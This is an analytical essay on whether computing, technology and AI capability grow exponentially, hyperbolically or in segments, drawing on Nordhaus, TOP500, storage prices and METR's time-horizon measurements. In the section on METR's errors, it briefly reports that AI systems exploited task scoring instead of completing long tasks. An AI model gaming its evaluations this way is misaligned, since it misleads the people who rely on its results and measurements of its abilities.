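In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus argued that the pace of progress in computing changed suddenly. He compiled data on 253 computing devices, from the abacus to machines of 2006, and expressed their power as a multiple of the speed of a person calculating by hand. Before the Second World War, the best machines were 10 to 100 times as fast as hand calculation. A change of pace in 1944 fitted the data best, although neighbouring years fitted almost as well.

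Nordhaus also estimated how fast the inflation-adjusted cost of computing power fell in each period. The last column converts each rate into a doubling time.

| Period | Fall in cost per year (logarithmic rate) | Doubling time of power per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
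| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

A hyperbola cannot produce this pattern. Its growth rate is q divided by the time left until the singularity date, so the rate can jump only if most of that time has run out. If the pre-war rate is assigned to 1900 and the 1945–1955 rate to 1950, growth became about 17 times as fast in those fifty years, even with a pre-war rate of 2.6%, the top of its 95% interval. A hyperbola that accelerated that much would have reached infinity in about 1953.

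The decades after the war don't fit a hyperbola either. Doubling times should have kept shrinking, but they lengthened from 1.5 years to 3.2 before dropping below one year after 1985. Nordhaus could not establish the cause of the slowdown. Part of it may reflect a change in the mix of machines, because the typical computer in the data had only half as much fast memory in the 1980s as in the 1970s, probably because of small personal computers. Nordhaus used all the machines with adequate data, so his series need not have the same shape as one that includes only record-setting machines. Still, the piecewise exponential also beat the hyperbola in both of Nagy and colleagues' computing series.

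Nordhaus's measure of computing power changed at about the time of the break, but that change doesn't explain the break. For early machines he mainly used the time needed to add numbers. From about 1944 he used a broader measure of the instructions a machine could carry out, and for later machines he used standard sets of test programs. A mismatch where two measures join could look like a change in progress, so Nordhaus checked for one by having a modern personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By a formula based mainly on arithmetic speed, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation, compared with 410 billion by the linked measures. Addition time alone also improved at nearly the same pace as the full index between 1900 and 1978.

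The pre-war figures are weak. Nordhaus considered the data reasonably reliable for only 12 of 32 early technologies, and published estimates for the same machine differed by as much as a factor of three. Performance also depended on the operator. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120. Nordhaus estimates that a champion using an abacus was about four and a half times as fast as someone calculating by hand, while a user at the lowest licence level was only about 10% faster.

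Errors of this size make the pre-war growth rate uncertain, but they are far too small to account for the acceleration. The power of the typical machine rose less than threefold between the late nineteenth century and the period from 1900 to 1939. At the average rate from the 1940s to the early 2000s, about 35% a year, it would have risen more than ten-thousandfold in thirty years.

### Stories from segments

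*What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for computing, divides the same history into three overlapping periods, with performance per dollar doubling every seven years between 1890 and 1960, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year from 1985. This puts the first change of pace in the late 1950s, when transistors were replacing vacuum tubes, while Nordhaus puts it during the Second World War. The seven-year figure hides the break that Nordhaus found because it averages the slow pre-war decades with the rapid progress after 1945.

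The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson's essay *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) describes a long-run curve that the Great Depression and the world wars did not meaningfully alter. In a comment that Nagy and colleagues quote, he warned that an analyst can tell "any choice of stories from the selection of segments", because people choose the segments after seeing the data.

The choice also affects singularity dates. A rough calculation places each doubling time from *What Next?* at the middle of its period, which gives 7 years in 1925, 2.3 in 1970 and 1 in 1992. A straight line through the first two points reaches zero in 1992, while a line through the last two reaches zero 17 years later, in 2009. Both dates have passed without computers becoming infinitely powerful.

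To reduce this freedom, Nagy and colleagues estimated the break date as part of the fit, requiring the two stretches to meet there. Unlike Nordhaus, they did not interpret the resulting dates as technological revolutions. The analyst still has to choose how many breaks to allow, and they expected the piecewise exponential to forecast poorly for that reason, since a trend that has changed once may change again. This happened in Nordhaus's figures, where the cost of computing began to fall much faster for a second time in 1985. Anyone who had fitted two stretches to the data up to that year and extended the second would have badly underestimated how far the cost would fall over the next decade.

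The same doubt applies to all four curves. Nagy and colleagues scored the curves on the same data they had fitted, and they warn that such in-sample fits are unreliable even with a penalty for extra parameters. The double exponential came third on BIC, but they could not rule out that it would forecast best. They had begun out-of-sample tests on a wider range of technologies.

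## What has measured technological performance done since the mid-1980s?

Over the past four decades, most measures of technological performance have improved at a steady or falling rate. Hyperbolic growth would require the rate to keep rising. The number of transistors on the largest chips has doubled about every two years on average, while improvement in supercomputers, memory chips and disk storage has slowed. Progress in DNA sequencing and growth in the computing power used to train AI models each sped up abruptly once. Only the world's total computing capacity had a doubling time that fell at every step, and that series ends in 2007.

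The years since 2004 are the most informative, because the six long series that a hyperbola fits well end in that year. A hyperbola fitted to them implies that doubling times should have kept shrinking afterwards.

### Doubling times by decade

The entries below are times in years. For prices, each entry is the time the price took to halve, which is also the time it took for a dollar to buy twice as much. If a row followed a hyperbola, each entry would be shorter than the one before it.

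Entries without an asterisk are calculated from the first and last values of each period. For example, the combined speed of the 500 supercomputers on the TOP500 list rose about 45-fold between November 2015 and June 2026, which is 5.5 doublings in 10.6 years, or one every 1.9 years. Entries with an asterisk are based on a published growth rate or doubling time. Dates in brackets show where the data cover different years.

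| Performance metric | 1985–95 | 1995–2005 | 2005–15 | 2015–26 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 0.9* | 1.1* (1995–2006) | 1.2 (2000–17) | 1.7* (since 2023) | slows |
| 500 supercomputers combined | – | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 | slows |
| Fastest supercomputer | – | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 | slows |
| Slowest of the 500 | – | 1.0 (1993–2005) | 1.4 | 2.9 | slows |
| Capacity of a memory chip | 1.5* | 2* (1998–2006) | 4* (2006–10) | – | slows |
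| Disk storage per dollar | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 6 to 18 | speeds up, then slows |
| Internet transit per dollar | – | 1.6 (1998–2005) | 1.4 (2005–10) | 3.0 (2010–24) | slows after 2010 |
| DNA sequencing per dollar | – | 1.6 (2001–07) | 0.6 (2007–15) | 5 (2015–22) | jumps once, then slows |
| AI training compute | 1.7* | 1.7* | 0.5* (from 2010) | 0.4* (from 2020) | jumps once |

Even large errors in the data would change most of these entries only slightly. If the figure for the supercomputers' combined speed in 1995 were wrong by a factor of two, the entry for 1995–2005 would still lie between 1.0 and 1.3 years, because speed doubled about nine times in that decade. The latest entry for disk storage is much less certain, because the price halved less than twice in that period.

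### Processors

Intel's 80386 processor of 1985 had 275,000 transistors, and Nvidia's B200 chip of 2024 has 208 billion. That is 19.5 doublings in 39 years, or one every two years, which is the pace of Moore's law. The B200 consists of two large pieces of silicon joined together, so transistor density has grown more slowly than the number of transistors per chip.

Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, grew exponentially until about 2004 and then levelled off. In their 2014 review, *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber used it as a counterexample to Kurzweil's claim that every aspect of information technology grows exponentially. They describe how chip makers kept adding transistors after 2004 but used them to put several processor cores on each chip. Kurzweil knew that clock speed had levelled off,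 but his 2005 book included a chart of it that relied on an industry forecast for 2001 to 2016, and actual speeds fell well short of that forecast.

Supercomputers show how little clock speed has mattered since then. A US Army cluster in TOP500 (2005), a ranking of the world's fastest computers, used 2,048 processors running at 3.4 gigahertz. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the processors in the ten fastest machines of June 2026 run at 1.55 to 3.1 gigahertz. The fastest machine, China's LineShine, has the lowest clock speed of the ten.

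LineShine makes up for this with 304 cores on each processor. Dividing each machine's measured speed by its number of cores and processors gives these growth rates between 2005 and 2026:

- Clock speed fell by more than half.
- Speed per core rose 37-fold, doubling about every four years.
- Speed per processor rose about 11,000-fold, doubling about every 1.6 years.

These are only two machines, and the Army cluster ranked 28th in its day, but neither fact can explain so large a contrast. An analyst who had chosen clock speed in 2004 as the measure of progress would have seen growth stop, even though the speed of a whole processor kept growing exponentially.

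### Computing per dollar

By 1999, growth in computing per dollar appeared to have accelerated repeatedly. In *What Next?*, the computer scientist Jim Gray linked a doubling time of seven years to machines without transistors, 2.3 years to machines with separate transistors, and one year to chips holding very large numbers of transistors. If that sequence had continued, the doubling time would now be well under a year.

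Gray's one-year doubling time combines improvements of 60% a year in hardware and 40% a year in software, which together slightly more than double performance. Hardware alone would have doubled about every 18 months. Yet Nordhaus, whose data cover hardware, found a doubling time of about a year from 1985 to 2006, so progress in the late 1980s and 1990s was exceptionally fast by either estimate.

The pace of improvement has since eased. The website HumanProgress gives the cost of a gigaflop, a billion calculations per second, as $46.4 million in 1984 and $956 in 2000, both in 2018 dollars, and $0.03 in late 2017. The cost therefore halved every 1.0 years before 2000 and every 1.2 years afterwards. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year after inflation since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years.

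These figures come from different kinds of hardware, and what counts as a "calculation" varies. Scientific computers traditionally work with 64-bit numbers, but a chip can handle shorter, less precise numbers much faster. The American supercomputer El Capitan reaches 1.8 exaflop/s (billion billion calculations per second) on the standard test and 16.7 on a test that allows mixed precision. Switching from one measure to the other partway through a series would add about three doublings without any improvement in the technology. If the 2017 price assumes low-precision arithmetic, the halving time after 2000 was closer to 1.5 years than 1.2.

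Epoch AI's rate also covers less than four years. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then jumped to roughly double as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It would therefore be risky to conclude that the long-run doubling time has settled at 1.7 years, but the figures make it unlikely that the doubling time has kept shrinking since 2000.

Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's series, which ends in 2004, with data on newer processors. The extended series stayed roughly straight on a logarithmic chart, although they judged this by eye and did not fit competing curves. They also warned that the trend might slow because of "dark silicon", the part of a chip that must stay off to prevent overheating.

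Kurzweil projected in 2005 that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay on his predictions, found that the best machine in his own later data fell short by a factor of about 100, or between six and seven doublings. Projecting an acceleration that did not continue would produce this kind of error.

### Supercomputers

The TOP500 project has ranked the world's 500 fastest known computers twice a year since 1993. It uses a single test, Linpack, in which a machine solves a large system of linear equations. Because the test has stayed the same, the list is one of the most consistent records of computing performance.

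The 1995 figures below come from TOP500 (1995) and the project's page on the *No. 1 system in November 1993 and November 1994 to December 1995*. The 2005 figures come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2005) and *November 2005* (2005). Speeds are in teraflop/s, or trillions of calculations per second.

| List | All 500 combined | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1995 | 4.8 | 0.17 | – |
| November 2005 | 2,300 | 281 | 1.6 |
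| November 2015 | 420,000 | 33,900 | 206 |
| June 2026 | 18,730,000 | 2,198,000 | 2,660 |

In *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, the list's editors, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), found that performance grew 1.91-fold a year until 2008. After that, the performance of the slowest machine on the list grew only 1.55-fold a year. Over eleven years, the first rate gives a factor of about 1,000 and the second a factor of about 100. Growth was therefore piecewise exponential, with a lower rate after 2008.

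To find the cause, the editors took newly listed machines without accelerators or other special processors and separated the speed of each processor from the number of processors per machine. Speed per processor grew by a constant factor of 1.45 a year, slightly below the 1.59 they used for Moore's law. The number of processors per machine grew by a factor of 1.29 a year until 2008 and 1.07 a year afterward. The earlier rate had exceeded Moore's law because buyers were building bigger machines, and the slowdown occurred mostly because machine size began to grow more slowly.

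*The Calm Before The Exascale Storm*, an article in the trade publication The Next Platform, instead attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern in which smaller transistors needed proportionally less power. The editors' data support their own explanation more directly, since speed per processor did not slow in their sample. The two explanations could still be connected, because extra processors became more expensive to run once shrinking transistors no longer saved as much power.

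A single test such as Linpack could also give a false picture of progress, so the editors compared the fastest machine each year with winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, which goes to outstanding scientific applications. The machines' Linpack speeds grew by a factor of 1.89 a year and the applications' speeds by 1.85, and the logarithms of the two had a correlation of 0.99. The applications ran at about half the Linpack speed on average, and that share changed little over two decades. Up to 2014, the Linpack trend was a good guide to the trend in at least the best real applications.

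Growth has not returned to its old rate since. TOP500's *Highlights* (2015) reported a "noticeable slowdown", and TOP500 (2020) a "flattening performance growth curve". The speed of the slowest machine on the list has grown by only about 27% a year since 2015. Growth in combined speed slowed less and then stayed roughly constant, with speed doubling every 2.0 years between 2015 and 2020 and every 1.9 years between 2020 and June 2026.

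Even that figure depends heavily on a few machines. Combined speed rose by 3.7 exaflop/s in the six months to June 2026, and LineShine alone accounted for 2.2 exaflop/s of the increase. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that on the following list the top ten did not change and only 27 systems were new, the fewest ever. Until about 2012, a typical list had around 190 new systems.

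The list includes only computers that their owners submit for ranking, and these are mainly scientific machines. The biggest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, but is not among the list's top ten. The slowdown is well documented for the listed machines, but it doesn't show that the construction of large computers has slowed in general.

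### Disks, memory and bandwidth

Disk storage came closest to following a hyperbola, and then departed from it completely. Pete Steege, writing on the blog of the disk maker Seagate, listed the price of a megabyte at five-year intervals:

| Year | Price per megabyte | Halving time since the previous price |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $233 | – |
| 1985 | $71 | 2.9 years |
| 1990 | $9 | 1.7 years |
| 1995 | $0.75 | 1.4 years |
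| 2000 | $0.0118 | 0.8 years |
| 2005 | $0.0006 | 1.2 years |

The halving time for storage prices fell three times in a row between 1980 and 2000, and a straight line through the four values reaches zero in about 2003. In 2000, the previous twenty years of data would have looked very much like a hyperbola with a singularity three years away. But the halving time was already lengthening by 2005, and it averaged 2.4 years over the following decade.

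A long average hides this change. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* calculates that prices fell tenfold about every 4.6 years between 1985 and 2015, a halving time of 1.4 years, and that they fell at the same rate over the sixty years from 1955. However, the halving time over five-year periods ranged from 0.8 to 2.9 years, and AI Impacts notes that prices barely fell between 2011 and 2015.

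In May 2015, the cheapest disks cost about $32 per terabyte. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that a 24-terabyte drive that had sold for as little as $239 now cost $499. The higher price is $21 per terabyte, which gives a halving time of about 18 years since 2015, while the lower price is $10 per terabyte, which gives about six years.

Smaller disks have not fallen in price since late 2018, when HumanProgress recorded an 8-terabyte drive at $199. Gear Live's *A 2TB SSD Now Costs $400* (2026) reports that drives of that size still cost roughly $200 in 2025 and had risen to roughly $400 by September 2026 because AI data centres were buying so many.

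A price depends on supply and demand as well as technology. Disks did not become worse at storing data in 2026, or in 2011, when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories and prices rose. The six-year figure is therefore a better guide to technological progress than the 18-year one, and it still shows a severe slowdown. The measured price also depends on which disks are included. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, a dataset that continues the main historical price series to 2026, uses the cheapest new consumer disk that Amazon itself sells each month. It excludes refurbished and data-centre drives, which can have quite different prices.

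Progress in computer memory slowed earlier and more gradually. Muehlhauser and Rieber cite a standard textbook showing that the capacity of DRAM chips, a computer's main working memory, doubled every 18 months for twenty years. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. They found that the fall in DRAM prices slowed in a similar way. Ordinary DRAM became about 46% cheaper per gigabyte between 2022 and 2025, but the stacked memory in AI chips became 35% more expensive from 2023 to 2025. Prices for both then surged in 2026.

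The available prices for bandwidth are rougher. The website Cost of Computing tracks internet transit, the wholesale connection a network buys to reach the rest of the internet. A megabit per second cost about $1,200 a month in 1998, $60 in 2005, $5 in 2010 and $0.20 in 2024. The price therefore halved about every 1.6 years in the first period, 1.4 years in the second and 3 years in the third. The site is anonymous and its figures are round numbers, so the small change before 2010 is not good evidence of acceleration. The slowdown after 2010 is large enough to be real.

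Some observers in the 1990s expected much faster growth. In 1995 the writer George Gilder predicted that bandwidth in use would triple every year, doubling about every eight months. Four years later, Gray thought this was too pessimistic. Their figures are for the bandwidth companies had installed, which can rise far faster than its price falls, particularly during an investment boom.

### DNA sequencing and solar modules

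The pace of improvement changed most in DNA sequencing. At centres funded by the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $7 million in late 2007. It was about $1,200 by late 2015 and about $500 in 2022. The time the cost took to halve dropped from 1.6 years to less than eight months, then lengthened to about five years.

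The drop began in early 2008, when the centres switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. Fitting a hyperbola to the costs from 2001 to 2015 would treat this switch as part of a continuous acceleration and give an early singularity date. A piecewise exponential would describe the change better, but it would also not have predicted the slowdown after 2015.

Solar module prices have fallen less dramatically, but also unevenly. They dropped from about $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, in 2019 dollars, halving about every five years on average. A shortage of purified silicon held prices up in the mid-2000s, and they fell very quickly once new factories opened. Measuring from the peak of the shortage would make progress appear to accelerate sharply, although much of the fall just brought prices back to the earlier trend.

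### Computing power for AI training

The computing power used to train AI models is the fastest-growing series in the table. The usual estimate is that it doubled about every 20 months before about 2010. Epoch AI found that it grew 4.4-fold a year after 2010, which is a doubling every 5.6 months.

For the most advanced language models, the rate since 2020 has been about five-fold a year, a doubling every 5.2 months. This is slightly faster than the earlier rate but is not clear evidence of further acceleration, because Epoch AI's 90% interval of four- to six-fold includes the earlier rate and the two estimates cover different groups of models.

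Training compute for individual models appears to have grown at the same steady pace. One language model from September 2010 took about 5.4 × 10¹⁶ calculations to train. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, the most of any training run known by mid-2026. That is 33 doublings in just under 15 years, or one every 5.4 months. The series therefore has one jump, around 2010, followed by about fifteen years of nearly constant exponential growth.

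Better chips account for only a small part of this growth. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, so only a factor of about 1.4 in the five-fold annual increase in computing comes from more computing per dollar. That is close to the 49% annual improvement that Epoch AI measures separately for AI chips. The series mainly reflects how much companies are willing to spend. It measures an input to AI, so it cannot show whether the resulting systems are improving at a rising rate.

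The total supply of AI computing has grown less steadily. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the computing power of newly added AI chips was growing about sixfold a year. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so its doubling time has lengthened from under five months to nine. The faster growth in 2023 could easily have been mistaken for the steep part of a hyperbola.

### The world's total capacity

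Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated how much information all the world's devices could store, send and process between 1986 and 2007. Their computing figures, as quoted in *Halfway to the Singularity*, are the best evidence of sustained acceleration in this period. Computing capacity rose 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007. The doubling time therefore fell from 15.6 months to 13.2 and then to 12.0.

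Three periods are too few to identify the curve, and these do not fit a hyperbola very well. A hyperbola's doubling time should fall by equal amounts in equal periods, but here the doubling time fell by 2.4 months and then by only 1.2. Extrapolating the first fall gives a singularity date of about 2036, and extrapolating the second gives about 2069. According to the essay, the acceleration would match Kurzweil's projection for total computing capacity if it continued until the 2040s, but it is doubtful that a trend from 1986 to 2007 can support such a long extrapolation.

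Total capacity also depends on how many devices people own, so it can accelerate even if the devices themselves don't improve any faster. The other capacities that Hilbert and López measured grew much more slowly. Storage grew by 23% a year, doubling about every 3.3 years, and two-way telecommunication grew by 28% a year, doubling about every 2.8 years.

### Different technologies, different constant rates

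Computing improves unusually fast, while most technologies improve so slowly that the change is hardly noticeable from one year to the next. Magee and colleagues measured 30 technologies over several decades and found that each improved at an approximately constant rate. Their measurements cover less than 15% of US patents, because few technologies have long performance records.

To estimate the rest, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* divided nearly all US patents into 1,757 technologies, each made up of inventions that perform the same function using the same body of knowledge. In the 30 measured cases, the best predictor of the improvement rate was how central a technology's patents were in the network of patent citations. The study used that relationship to estimate a rate for every technology, from 1.9% a year for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles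 to 228.8% for a type of network software. At those rates, performance would take about 37 years to double in the slowest case and well under a year in the fastest. Most of the fastest-improving technologies involve software.

The 1,757 estimates cannot show acceleration, because the method assigns each technology a single rate. The evidence for constant rates comes from the measured cases, particularly 2016 work by Farmer and François Lafond, who found that technologies follow a random walk around an exponential trend. Each year's growth is a fixed average plus a random shock, so a run of good or bad years can look like acceleration or a slowdown even though the underlying rate has not changed.

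This could explain some of the variation in the table, such as the small changes in transit prices before 2010. It is less convincing for DNA sequencing, where the change of pace was huge and coincided with a new kind of machine. The sequencing case also suggests how individual technologies can improve at constant rates even though Nagy and colleagues found acceleration. Their series follow a function, such as calculation, through a succession of technologies. If each new technology improves at a constant but faster rate than the one it replaces, the record for the function will accelerate until no faster replacement arrives.

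## Is AI capability growing faster than exponentially?

Over the record as a whole, AI capability has grown faster than exponentially, because its growth rate rose around 2024. The length of software task that the best systems can complete doubled about every seven months in the years after 2019, and it now doubles in less than four months. Most of the evidence looks like a shift from one steady growth rate to a higher one, rather than the continuously rising rate of hyperbolic growth. But the record is short, and its latest measurements are the least reliable.

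Unlike training compute, capability has no natural unit, so analysts have to construct one.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system by the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time a human expert needs. The AI is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays professionals to attempt each one and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it used for most of 2026, METR had no valid measurement and relied on an expert's estimate.

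The AI system then attempts each task, usually six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p/(1−p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time. The constant b determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The left side of the equation is then zero, so the horizon equals 2^(a/b). For a system with b = 0.7 and a horizon of two hours, the curve gives a 67% chance of success on a one-hour task and 33% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about half an hour.

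A model may always succeed at some tasks about as long as its 50% horizon and always fail at others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To get a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. METR doesn't use the release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

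### Doubling times since 2019

In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated the pace of growth in individual years. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a new task suite with more long tasks and compared it with the old one. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figure after a later correction.

| Estimate | Models released | Doubling time in days (interval) |
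|---|---|---|
| METR, old suite | since 2019 | 196 (162–223) |
| METR, new suite | since 2019 | 197 |
| METR, old suite | since 2023 | 165 (129–211) |
| METR, new suite | since 2023 | 131 |
| New suite, corrected | since 2023 | 129 (104–158) |
| ryan_greenblatt | in 2024 | about 185 |
| ryan_greenblatt | in 2025 | about 135 |

In both task suites, growth has been faster since 2023 than over the whole period. Changing the suite shortened the estimated recent doubling time by a fifth but left the long-run estimate unchanged, so how much faster recent growth appears depends on the tasks.

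The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

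METR still describes this growth as exponential. It reports that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also describes the November trend as exponential. METR publishes a steeper rate for recent years but does not claim that the rate is still rising.

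The doubling time fell by 50 days between 2024 and 2025. If growth were hyperbolic, it should have fallen by another 50 in 2026, to about 85 days. The reported figure is 110 days, a fall of about 25. The comparison is rough because the three figures come from different task suites and the last one may include models from before 2026.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the level of the time horizon more than its growth. If every task took twice as long as METR estimates, all the horizons would double and the doubling time would stay the same. Only an error whose relative size varies with task length can change the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as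 10%. The check did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than estimated.

Other errors mostly affect the longest tasks and time horizons, where they could create a false acceleration or hide a real one. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons much more than early ones, which lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the AI had exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. Human completion times are also least reliable for long tasks. According to METR, only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January suite had measured times.

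In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 130 days, the ends of that interval are more than 15 months of progress apart. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. A bend in the trend that began in 2026 would therefore have been almost impossible to see until the longer tasks became available in November.

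### A hyperbola with three dates

In August 2025, shortly after the release of GPT-5, a user of the forum LessWrong fitted the general hyperbola C/(t∗−t)^q to METR's horizons. The idea came from condensed-matter physics, where some quantities diverge this way near a critical point. The user chose q and used a computer to find the singularity date t∗. The feedback exponent in the table is r = 1 + 1/q, so a larger q means weaker feedback.

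| q | r | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 11 December 2027 |

Even with q = 1, the hyperbola's mean squared error was a third of the exponential's. The author took this as evidence for hyperbolic growth and favoured values of q up to 3, partly because such exponents are usually close to 1 in physics.

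Another forum user found the mistake. The author had fitted the exponential to the logarithms of the horizons and the hyperbola to the raw values, then compared their errors on the raw scale. That gave the exponential a total squared error of 1.29, against 0.209 for the hyperbola with q = 2. With both curves fitted to the raw values, the exponential's error fell to 0.107, about half the hyperbola's. With both fitted to the logarithms, the gap was wider, with an error of 1.29 for the exponential and about 6.9 for the hyperbola. The author accepted the correction and added it to the post.

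This removed the evidence for a hyperbola but did not show that growth was exponential. The same user found that a double exponential was almost indistinguishable from an exponential over the years with data, and that an S-shaped curve fitted just as well by eye.

The original results already showed the hyperbola's error falling as q rose, all the way to q = 40, where r is 1.025 and the curve is nearly an exponential. The small values of q that gave early dates fit the data less well.

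The singularity dates depended more on the author's choice of q than on the data, because the fit in effect estimated the current growth rate and q converted that rate into a date. From q = 2 onward, each extra unit of q made the date about 194 days later. A hyperbola's growth rate is q divided by the time left until the singularity, so for a curve to match the current growth rate, the time left must be proportional to q. A step of 194 days corresponds to a doubling time of 0.693 × 194, or 134 days, which is almost exactly what ryan_greenblatt measured for 2025.

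All three of the favoured dates have passed, and the time horizon is about a work week. For several months, though, the hyperbola with q = 3 was the better forecast. The table extends both curves from GPT-5's horizon, using the corrected fit's doubling time of 137 days for the exponential.

| Date and system | Exponential | Hyperbola, q = 3 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
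| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.0 hours | 5.1 hours | about 5 hours |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.7 hours | 10 hours | about 12 hours |
| Mid-November 2026, GPT-6 Astra | 24 hours | infinite | about 40 hours |

In February 2026, the hyperbola looked like the better of the two forecasts. Its curve then reached a month of work, about 167 hours, in late July and infinity on 15 November, five days before METR published its update. METR changed its tasks twice during this period, so the smaller differences in the table mean little, but no change of tasks could explain the difference in the last row.

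The exponential forecast was also too low. Going from 2.3 hours to 40 in the fifteen months between GPT-5 and the update takes just over four doublings, or one every 3.7 months, which is close to METR's figure. An exponential that sped up once therefore fits these four points better than either forecast.

### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support an approaching plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

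h = γ/(1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The constants δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and the timing. The curve rises fastest at its inflection point, where it reaches half the ceiling. The best fit put that point at 6 June 2025, already in the past.

The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison has the same flaw as the LessWrong one. Ge and colleagues scored both curves on raw horizons, which they had also used to fit the sigmoid, whereas METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable.

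Later models rule out this curve, which reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2.3 hours, so the ceiling should be less than about 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and even the lower end of its wide uncertainty interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is more than eight times the ceiling.

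The sigmoid also has the wrong shape for the data. On a logarithmic chart, it starts as a straight line and can only bend downward, but the time horizon trend has bent upward since 2023.

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which divides capability into two parts:

h = γ₁·base·(1 + γ₂·reasoning)

The first part is the ability of the underlying language model. The second is the ability to reason step by step before answering. Companies began to train models explicitly for this with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, and this part counts only for models with that training. Each part follows its own sigmoid, and because the two are multiplied, rapid growth in the second can hide a plateau in the first. The fit put the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The mean squared error was 204 with sigmoids for both parts and 2,875 with exponentials.

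They also prove a result about a simplified version, a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Growth is exponential before the first inflection point, slows as each component passes its own, and levels off after the last. Exponential growth continues only if new components keep arriving. A record series that passes from one technology to the next follows the same pattern, and Ge and colleagues draw the same conclusion, that extrapolating the trend means predicting further breakthroughs.

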